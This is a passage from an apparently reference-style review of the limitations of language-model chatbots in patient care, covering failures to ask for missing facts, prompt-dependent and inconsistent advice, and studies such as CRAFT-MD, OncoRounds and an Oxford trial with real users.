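# Limitations of language-model applications for patient care: dialogue, prompt dependence, non-reproducibility and medical reasoning

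## What patient-care applications do and how their limitations were catalogued

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution. Patients use chatbots built on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to ask about symptoms, prepare for appointments and understand medical documents. The term patient-care application covers any LLM product that patients or their carers converse with or whose output they read, whether its maker designed it for health or for general use.

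Researchers have tested these applications since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several faults recur in their reports. An application may fail to ask for a fact it needs. Its advice may change when the patient rewords or repeats a question. It may misunderstand medical information, or reason badly from information it has understood.

### From a patient's message to an answer

When a patient sends a message, the application puts it into a longer text called the prompt, which contains everything the model receives before it answers. The prompt usually starts with hidden instructions from the developer, such as what tone to take or when to recommend emergency care. The earlier turns of the conversation follow, and then the new message. Some applications also search a medical database or the web and paste the passages they find into the prompt. This technique, called retrieval-augmented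 generation, supplies current medical text without further training the model.

The patient's own records can enter the same way. Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to US adults in July 2026, lets users connect Apple Health and records from supported hospital systems. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using them, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company also warns there that connected records may be incomplete or out of date and can, for example, still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking.

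The model then computes a probability for every possible next piece of text (a word or part of one), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The selection is normally partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. The model uses only the prompt and the patterns from its training, so a fact that the patient has not mentioned and no record contains cannot affect the answer unless the application requests it. Every word in the prompt affects the probabilities, including words with no medical content.

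### What patients use them for

Patients use these applications in four main ways. They ask general questions about conditions and treatments. They ask how urgent a problem is, which is a form of triage (sorting patients by how quickly they need care). The application answers with a disposition, a recommended level of care ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Under-triage is a disposition less urgent than the reference standard requires. Patients also give a chatbot their medical history before a visit so that the doctor starts with a summary, and they paste in lab results, radiology reports or discharge letters to have them explained in plain words.

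Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. A quarter said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Overall, 34% use them for at least one of the eight health reasons the survey listed. The share is 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those aged 65 and over, so the age group with the most illness uses them least. Nearly all users find the information at least somewhat helpful, but this is evidence of satisfaction rather than accuracy, since patients often can't check the answers.

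Chatbots have only begun to take medical histories in clinics. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians at one hospital monitored each conversation live. No conversation met the researchers' preset safety criteria for stopping it, but the physicians stepped in with corrections or additions in up to six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which did not compare the chatbot with anything else.

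The range of products widened during 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week who bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January. These are the company's own counts, and the pace of growth is hard to judge because OpenAI was still giving the 230 million figure in mid-June, in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Among early testers of the health feature, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place in ordinary chats, outside the space OpenAI had set aside for them.

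Other suppliers have followed. Apple and OpenEvidence, a company best known for a tool that answers clinicians' questions, launched a conversational health app in November, along with a study of answer quality and consumer trust (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*). The US government runs a general chatbot, America.gov. For CBS News, the physician Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found both right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*).

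Researchers mostly test such products without patients. A common method is the vignette, a short written patient case whose correct answer the researchers have decided beforehand. The dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergencies concerns tests of this sort. Vignettes are cheap and repeatable, but they usually include the relevant facts already, so the application has little to ask about.

### The 2025 catalogue of limitations

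Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care*, collected the limitations that researchers had reported up to the end of 2023. They searched five databases in January 2024 and found 4,349 records, or 2,991 after removing duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts reduced these to 126, and the final set contained 89 studies from 29 medical specialties. They excluded studies aimed only at clinicians and studies of pharmacy, psychology or psychosocial support, so the catalogue does not cover chatbots used as therapists.

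The studies differed too much in design for the team to pool their scores, so it used free line-by-line coding instead. Busch gave a short label, or code, to what each study reported about uses and limitations, without a list fixed in advance, then grouped the codes into themes and the themes into a tree. Busch and Hoffmann then rechecked every study to make sure they had applied the codes consistently. The tree has two main branches. Design limitations concern the model itself, such as its training data, its fitness for medicine and its capacity for dialogue. Output limitations concern the text it produces, which may be incomplete, wrong, unsafe or different each time.

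| Limitation | Branch | Studies (of 89) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised for medical use | Design | 46 | 51.7% |
| – of which: limited clinical reasoning | Design | 7 | 7.9% |
| – of which: misunderstood medical information or terms | Design | 7 | 7.9% |
| Limited engagement and dialogue | Design | 10 | 11.2% |
| Output depends on the prompt or input | Output | 27 | 30.3% |
| Non-reproducibility | Output | 38 | 42.7% |
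| – of which: output varies | Output | 34 | 38.2% |
| – of which: unreliable references | Output | 20 | 22.5% |

The percentages are shares of studies that mention a limitation, not error rates. The 7.9% for clinical reasoning means that seven papers reported weak reasoning; the models in those papers may have reasoned badly in 1% of cases or in half of them. A low percentage can also mean that few studies tested for the limitation. A study that only grades a chatbot's reply to a single question can't show whether the model would have asked a follow-up, and that alone could keep the figure for dialogue low. Studies coded for a limitation also did not always measure it. Busch and colleagues counted bias only when a study found it in its results, not when it raised bias as a theoretical concern, but they describe no such filter for the other codes.

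The figure for non-reproducibility needs more care than the rest because the category combines output that changes from run to run with references that readers cannot rely on. Unreliable references would be a fault even if the model returned the same false citation every time. The review reports changing output in 34 studies but cites only 22 beside that number, so the true share may be closer to a quarter than to 38%.

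Most of the models in the catalogue are also old. The 89 studies examined 124 models, counting a model once for each study that tested it. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, made up 53.2% of these and GPT-4 another 26.6%, and both are several generations old as of December 2026. Busch and colleagues expected some of their codes to become obsolete and gave the example of limited internet access, which 22 studies had reported but which stopped applying to GPT-4 when it gained web browsing in May 2023. The catalogue is good evidence that each fault has occurred and supplies a usable vocabulary for describing them, but it can't show how often they occur now.

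### A later review of mostly older products

Khosravi, Zamaninasab and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models*, searched three databases in September 2025 and included 81 studies, four fifths of them from 2024 and 2025. They sorted the limitations by whether they concerned the model's input, processing or output. Much of their list resembles the earlier catalogue by Busch and colleagues. Eleven sources report inconsistent answers, fifteen report a need for careful prompt wording, and gaps in accuracy are the most frequently cited limitation. But the two reviews are only loosely comparable, because this one covers healthcare content of every kind, including professional exams and medical education, while Busch and colleagues included only material for patients.

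A review with a later search date did not always cover newer products. Khosravi and colleagues list an inability to ask clarifying questions, citing only a 2023 article about ChatGPT and fungal infections. They also report a cap of 40 questions per three hours in ChatGPT 4.0, a limit of about 650 words per reply, and a lack of conversation memory in ChatGPT 3.5. These limitations concern old versions of ChatGPT. In June 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it gives to free users, as better than its predecessors at asking for relevant context. This is the company's own description, not a measurement of how well the model asks. Still, "inability" is no longer accurate, because current models can ask clarifying questions. It remains unclear how often they ask the question that matters.

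Some entries rest on sources that have nothing to do with medicine. The only citation for the finding that LLMs lack clinical experience and judgement is a conference paper on assessing the condition of bridges, and the entries on latency and hardware cite a comparison of two microcontrollers. Khosravi and colleagues also word their main causal claim too strongly. They conclude that faults in output stem mainly from flaws in the input data, but they took this from other literature and did not test it. The claim fits poorly with answers that vary between runs, because the model selects each piece of text partly by chance, however good its training data were.

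### Do general models need to be specialised for medicine?

About half of the studies in the 2025 catalogue listed as a limitation that the models were "not optimised" for medicine. Busch and colleagues questioned whether a tool made for medicine would do better. They pointed out that ChatGPT had passed medical licensing exams without special training, and cited a study in which further training on biomedical text brought no gain.

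In a June 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared two specialised tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models scored higher on all three sets of questions. On US licensing-exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider in open-ended health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the specialised tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

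*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the heavy criticism the study drew. The first two sets of questions came from public benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, and a panel of three AI models graded the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models may have been trained on these questions and their answers. Oermann's team then added 100 questions based on real physician queries, with three blinded physicians from a pool of 12 rating each response, and the general models again performed better. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved in the study, found this the most compelling part but noted that a holistic rating favours models that write fluently. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce it, since the team released example questions but not the full set. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and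 called for a retraction. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal requires.

A second comparison, also from June, had the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence and asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five criteria. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate, and the other two won about as often as they lost. OpenEvidence itself ran the survey, under a plan it had agreed with the authors, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it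 emailed completed the evaluation.

Each side won on questions that had been put to its own kind of tool. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT system and theirs from OpenEvidence. The source of the questions cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led, though by less, on HealthBench questions in the second study, and the first study had put it far behind on the same benchmark. The main differences there were the graders and the method. AI models marked answers against a rubric in one study, while specialists chose between two answers in the other. Some of the general models were also newer. Head-to-head results like these depend heavily on who grades the answers and how.

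The evidence supports only a narrow conclusion. A general model can match or beat a specialised one on medical questions, so "not optimised for medicine" does not explain much by itself, and a product's medical label guarantees little. Neither study provides much evidence about the other faults in the catalogue. Feng and colleagues left out questions from the middle of a conversation and set the general models' temperature to zero. These were sensible choices for a fair comparison, but they also hid weak dialogue and run-to-run variation.

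### Five ways to get one headache wrong

Suppose a patient consults an application about a sudden, severe headache that peaked within seconds, and the application recommends rest and a painkiller. This advice is wrong because pain that peaks within about a minute can mean bleeding around the brain and calls for emergency care, whereas pain that builds over an afternoon usually has a milder cause. The advice alone doesn't show why the application made the mistake, and there are at least five possible reasons.

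An application's dialogue is weak when it fails to ask for a deciding fact that the patient left out. For example, a patient may write only "terrible headache since lunch", and the application never asks how fast the pain came on.

The application may also give inconsistent advice when the patient does describe the onset of the pain. If it advises calling an ambulance for "the pain peaked within seconds" but taking a painkiller for "it went from nothing to awful in a few seconds", it shows prompt dependence, because the two messages are clinically equivalent inputs that give the same medical facts in different words. If the patient sends the same message twice and is advised to call an ambulance the first time and take a painkiller the second, the fault is non-reproducibility. This is also a decision flip, because the advice itself has changed and not just its phrasing.

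The application can also misread the information it has. For example, a patient writes that a headache began three hours ago and peaked within seconds, but the reply discusses a headache that has been building for three hours. In other cases, the reply states the onset correctly but the reasoning is faulty. It attributes the pain to migraine because the patient has had migraines before, without raising the possibility of a bleed.

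## Weak dialogue: failing to ask for missing information

Information-seeking means deciding which missing facts to ask for before giving advice. It is a separate skill from conversation, because a chatbot can write fluent, sympathetic replies without ever asking for the fact that determines the right advice. It also differs from reasoning over a complete case, where the model only has to interpret facts that somebody has already collected.

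Doctors rely heavily on what they learn by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

### What one question is worth

Suppose that 1% of patients who complain of a headache have a dangerous cause, such as bleeding around the brain. The application can ask whether the pain peaked within a minute. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is the share of patients with the condition who would say yes, divided by the share of patients without it who would. Let that ratio be 10, a round number for illustration. The rule for updating is:

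odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A "yes" changes the odds to 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

At the same rates, ten of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and nine of those ten say yes. About 89 of the other 990 also say yes, so nine of the 98 patients who say yes have a bleed. Of the 902 who say no, only one has a bleed, a risk of about 0.1%.

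Suppose a service sends anyone with a risk above 2% to the emergency department. If it never asks the question, it puts every patient's risk at 1% and all 1,000 stay at home, including the ten with a bleed. If it asks, it sends 98 people to the emergency department and misses one bleed. The question is valuable because one of its answers changes the advice. An answer with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise the risk only from 1% to 1.2%, which would leave the advice the same. An application can therefore ask many relevant questions and still omit one that would change its advice.

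### Why a model may answer too early

Training is one likely reason models fail to ask for missing information. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) points out that most training rewards a model for a correct final answer to a complete problem, not for asking the questions that would complete it. Exams have the same bias, since they supply the facts and always include a right answer. This explanation is plausible, but Ravenda and colleagues did not retrain a model to test it.

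In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) measured how often models answer when no option is correct. They removed the correct option from medical exam questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still picked a wrong option about 70% of the time. On one of the two exams, the rate was 64% for GPT-5.4 and 81% for Claude Opus 4.7.

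An early answer also affects later ones, because the model's replies become part of the prompt. If an application has written that a headache sounds like a tension headache, that sentence still influences the next reply when the patient mentions that it began suddenly.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when a user provides information gradually. They used tasks outside medicine, such as programming and school mathematics. They split each task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower than when the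 models received the whole task at once. When the same pieces arrived together in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the tasks explains little of the loss.

In the programming and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 out of 100 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. The two groups of conversations may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that waiting caused the better scores. But the answers also grew longer with each attempt, which is consistent with models continuing to build on early guesses after the user had supplied the real details.

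Later papers disagree more about the cause of the loss than about whether it occurs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability, and report a method that reduces it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that for some systems much of the loss comes from rewording the question as a set of clues. The problem persists in models newer than those Laban and colleagues tested. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which includes GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, reports relative drops of up to about 30% when users change what they want during a conversation.

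In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, the simulated user eventually supplies every missing fact, whether or not the model asks. A real patient may never mention the deciding fact unless asked. The experiment therefore measures how much answering early lowers a model's performance, but not how much failing to ask does.

### First replies to vague messages

Handler and colleagues also tested the five models on 861 questions from the benchmark HealthBench. Some were vague questions with no obvious danger signs, where physicians had judged that a good answer needed more context. The models answered too early in 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of these cases. When a vague question did contain signs of urgency, the rate was only 5% to 36%. AI models graded the answers, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The models appear to respond to alarming words much more reliably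 than to missing facts. This is a serious weakness in patient care, because patients often don't know which of their symptoms are alarming.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" into ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Instant. The reply began with advice about fluids and bland food, then listed warning signs, and ended with four questions, one of them about major medical conditions. That was the right question to ask, because a patient with diabetes who has skipped an insulin injection could be developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. But a sick patient may stop reading long before reaching the questions.

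They then ran four scripted cases on three models that approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When a patient wrote "chest hurt", all three models instead opened with emergency warnings, the same pattern that Handler and colleagues found. For the vomiting patient, none of the models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. Four cases with deliberately misleading openings can't show how often models give such early advice in practice. Early advice is not always unsafe, since telling a vomiting patient to sip water does little harm if the urgent questions follow and the patient answers them.

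### Full cases compared with conversations

A more direct test is to give a model the same case twice, once as a complete text and once as a patient whom it must question. Johri, Jeong and colleagues ran this test on 2,000 cases from 12 specialties in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (January 2025). In their framework, CRAFT-MD, one AI model plays the patient, answering in everyday language from the written case, and another grades the final diagnosis. Dermatologists checked 180 of the conversations. They judged the simulated patient's answers relevant and complete 94% of the time and agreed with the AI grader in 93% of cases.

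All four models did worse in conversation. GPT-4 was the strongest:

| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy with four answer choices | Accuracy without choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation with follow-up questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The same conversation, rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Without answer choices, GPT-4's questions raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 26.4%. In the multiple-choice version, rewriting the conversation as a paragraph recovered only about 4 of the 19 points lost, so most of the loss probably came from facts that never entered the conversation. Weak questioning may not explain all the missing facts, because the written cases could include physical examination findings, while the instructions told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family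 history. In the conversations that the dermatologists checked, GPT-4 collected a complete relevant history 71% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 31%.

Multiple-choice scores can also hide a failure to ask, because a model can score fairly well without asking anything. *MediQ* (2024) introduced a benchmark that starts each case with partial information and lets the model request more, and found that GPT-4 and Llama-3 struggled to gather what they needed. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the MediQ cases without allowing any questions. On the cases from CRAFT-MD, the model chose the right option 69% of the time with partial information, compared with 91% with full information.

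The simulated patients in these benchmarks may not behave like real ones. Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPI*, warn that such patients can be too cooperative or reveal key facts too early, which would make the test too easy. Simulated patients can also be too reticent. Ravenda and colleagues told theirs to answer briefly and volunteer nothing, whereas many real patients offer details without being asked. The gap between full cases and conversations therefore depends partly on how talkative the simulated patient is.

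Some evidence suggests that the weakness also occurs outside simulations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones. However, that test grades the model's answers, not the questions it asks. Studies with real people, such as an Oxford trial and the clinic study of Google's AMIE chatbot, are a better check.

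### Asking too little and failing to conclude

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, September 2026), a larger comparison, turned 1,387 diagnostic cases into conversations of up to 20 turns. All 15 models did worse in these conversations than with the complete record, by 13 to 39 percentage points. Between 90% and 99% of the models' questions were relevant, but they uncovered only 10% to 37% of the recorded facts. Models that uncovered more facts did not always diagnose better. Kimi K2.5 had the highest accuracy, 42%, after uncovering 14% of the facts, while HuatuoGPT uncovered 37% and reached 36% accuracy.

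The team also examined 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One consultation could show several faults:

- In 40%, the model hedged instead of giving a diagnosis.
- In 30%, it asked too little and missed questions that reviewers considered decisive.
- In 13%, it stopped at a broad label although the case supported a more specific one.
- In 9%, it gave no usable diagnosis at all.

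Failure to ask was therefore not the most common fault. Mohamed and colleagues describe models that hedged or recommended further tests even after obtaining enough evidence. The benchmark counts this as an error because it requires a diagnosis. In a patient-care application, "this could be several things, so see a doctor today" might be good advice. The 30% figure is more relevant here, but it comes from three models that were already old when the paper appeared.

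Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient on 60 difficult cases. They averaged 48% correct in about 7 turns, while five models averaged 27% in about 12. This partly answers the objection about simulated patients, since the physicians could get the deciding facts from this one. It also shows that stopping early isn't a fault in itself, since the physicians asked fewer questions and did better. But the sample is small, and the comparison didn't include the newer models in the benchmark.

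### Deciding which tests to request

OncoRounds, a benchmark from July 2026, tests how well models seek information in specialist hospital work. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 complex blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to long-term treatment planning. On each turn, the model could request one item, such as a scan or a biopsy result, or commit to an answer. The score combined the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68%, and the average was 56%.

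Models that requested a larger share of the available data scored higher (correlation 0.69). This does not show that requesting more would improve a given model's score, because a better model may both request more data and interpret it better. The drop in the last round is stronger evidence that models fail to ask for information they need. They obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. Several requested just one or two items before answering.

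Early mistakes tended to persist. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, the models had corrected 34% by the last round. This figure understates their improvement, because the last round required a much more specific diagnosis. A model that correctly moved from a bone-marrow disorder to acute leukaemia still got only partial credit if it left out the exact subtype. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

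Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the reasoning traces of 17 models. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that some models write before their final answer. Claude gave 91% of the traces at least 6 out of 10, the threshold for high-quality reasoning. The paper's results section reports a positive correlation of 0.56 between these scores and accuracy, although its abstract calls the two "decorrelated". Models with better traces tended to be more accurate, but a good trace did not guarantee a correct answer. A model can interpret three test results correctly in its trace and still fail to request a fourth that it needs.

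OncoRounds tests specialist work-up, not conversation with patients. The models requested items from a case file and never had to phrase a question for a worried person or interpret a vague answer. The only finding that applies to patient-care applications is the risk that a model will stop gathering information too soon, and even that is an inference from 20 unusually hard cases.

### Do newer models ask better questions?

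Newer models scored higher in OncoRounds, so the older results may overstate the present problem. The most recent large test, which Ravenda and colleagues published in November 2026, had mixed results. They built simulated encounters from 1,000 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model started with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, then had up to 50 turns to question the patient and request examinations or tests. Each model also diagnosed the cases from the full records. In a third condition, every model received the interviews that GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted, without GLM's diagnoses, and had to finish the cases.

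| Model | Full record | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

These figures count partly correct diagnoses as successes. GPT-6 Luna was far more accurate than the older Llama 4 Scout in both settings, but its accuracy fell slightly more when it had to conduct the interview itself (36.5 points against 34.3). Its better medical knowledge did not make it better at asking questions. The loss varies between models, and was only about 25 points for GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

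The best evidence that weak questioning causes much of the loss in accuracy comes from giving models an interview conducted by another model. Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy when it worked from GLM's questions and test requests, while GPT-6 Luna recovered only about a quarter of its loss this way. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that even GLM failed to collect important evidence. That is probably true, but the interview also spread the facts over many turns, and the work of Laban and colleagues suggests that this alone can reduce accuracy. Giving the models a written summary of each interview would have separated the two effects.

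Failed encounters were no shorter than successful ones, and for most models they ran slightly longer. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by more than 20 points. *DIPSY* (2026), a November test of psychiatric interviews, similarly found that Gemini 3.8 Flash asked the best-targeted questions and held the shortest interviews.

None of the seven models in the November test was a flagship, and the journal picks instructive cases, which are usually rare or confusing. Many of the deciding facts were scans or laboratory results that a patient at home couldn't supply. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the best current chatbots handle ordinary complaints such as headaches. But all seven models' scores dropped, which is still good evidence that the fault persists in late 2026.

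### Can an interview procedure repair the fault?

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that simply telling a model to ask questions lowered its diagnostic accuracy in the MediQ experiments. MediQ's own system did better by improving how the model estimated its confidence, which helps it decide whether to answer or keep asking.

More detailed instructions change the order of a conversation more easily than its content. Hua and colleagues told their three models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. None of the 12 first replies then included home-care advice any longer. But in the vomiting case, two of the three models still did not ask about chronic illness or medicines in their first reply, a question that would have revealed the diabetes. Handler and colleagues had similarly limited success with a safety prompt, which reduced premature answers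 on the HealthBench questions by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Other systems don't leave the choice of question entirely to the model. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes several. MedClarify keeps a list of candidate diagnoses and picks the question whose answer should narrow the list most, following the same logic as the likelihood-ratio example. MAI-DxO assigns the model separate roles, including one that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Marozzo and Liò also built a related procedure, but for faults in machinery such as water pumps.

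Ravenda and colleagues suggest using one model to conduct the interview and another to make the diagnosis. Their test in which models diagnosed from each other's interviews approximates this design. GPT-6 Luna reached 56.3% from GLM's interviews and GLM reached 54.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The stronger diagnostician added little because the interviews lacked the facts it needed.

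## Conversations with real people: two studies with different results

Simulated patients withhold facts because researchers have instructed them to, whereas real people may leave out a fact because it seems unimportant, misread the reply, or give up before the chatbot has finished asking questions. A bad outcome can therefore come from the model, the user, or the way the conversation is designed, including who asks the questions.

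In a 2026 Oxford trial, members of the public who used chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than people who looked things up in their usual way, and they were worse at naming the likely condition. By contrast, in a 2026 study at a Boston clinic, a chatbot that led the interview included the eventual diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses for nine out of ten patients.

### The Oxford trial

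For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, imagining that the illness was their own. One scenario described a 20-year-old student who developed a severe headache at the cinema. Others described illnesses ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. All ten included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

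Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that could explain each case. A participant's list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from these four doctors' combined list.

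The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group that could use any source they would normally turn to at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, slightly under half of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

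Disposition accuracy did not differ significantly between the arms. Across all arms, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every arm tended to underestimate the urgency. Six hundred responses per arm are too few to rule out a difference of about five percentage points in either direction, but a large benefit from these chatbots is unlikely. GPT-4o users were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

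### Where the correct answers were lost

The models did much better without the participants. Given the full scenarios and the same questions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average.

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
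| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, from the model alone to the model in conversation, averages about 26 percentage points. Missing facts probably explain much of it, but not necessarily all. In the direct test, the team asked each model to name conditions. A participant might ask only what to do about the pain, which a model can answer without naming any condition.

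The second drop is larger, at least 34 points on average, and it occurred after the model had mentioned a correct condition. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so participants who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored between 66% and 73%. Instead, they chose among the suggestions, and their choices were only slightly better than picking at random. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Better questions from the model would do little to reduce this drop.

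Some replies may also be hard to act on even when their content is sound. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice, a reply to a vague question about dizziness combined self-care advice, a list of circumstances that would call for urgent care, and a request for more information. Each part is reasonable, but the patient has to work out which one applies now.

The models also often chose the wrong level of care when tested without users. GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%, so even a perfect exchange of information would have left many people with the wrong advice about where to go. Participants who used the models were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, though for Llama 3 the gap between the model and its users was not statistically significant.

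### What went wrong in the transcripts

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these users mentioned further symptoms later, either because the model asked or of their own accord. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would normally ask about. The paper doesn't report how many of the seven users were answering a question from the model, which would have been the most direct measure of whether its questions helped.

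The models also made mistakes that were not caused by missing facts. In two conversations, the model gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused its reply on a term in the user's message that was not central to the scenario, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In another reply, the model gave part of a US telephone number, and in the same conversation it advised calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

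Users contributed to the failures in other ways. Several asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. Two appear to have treated the chatbot like a person when deciding whether to believe it, and one of them remarked on how confident it seemed. Another user held back a detail to test the model's suggestions against it later. But some users corrected the model. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

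Thirty transcripts are too few to establish how common each fault is, but they suggest that both the users and the model contributed to the failures, since an incomplete opening message does harm only if the model then fails to ask for the missing information.

### Opposite advice about a brain haemorrhage

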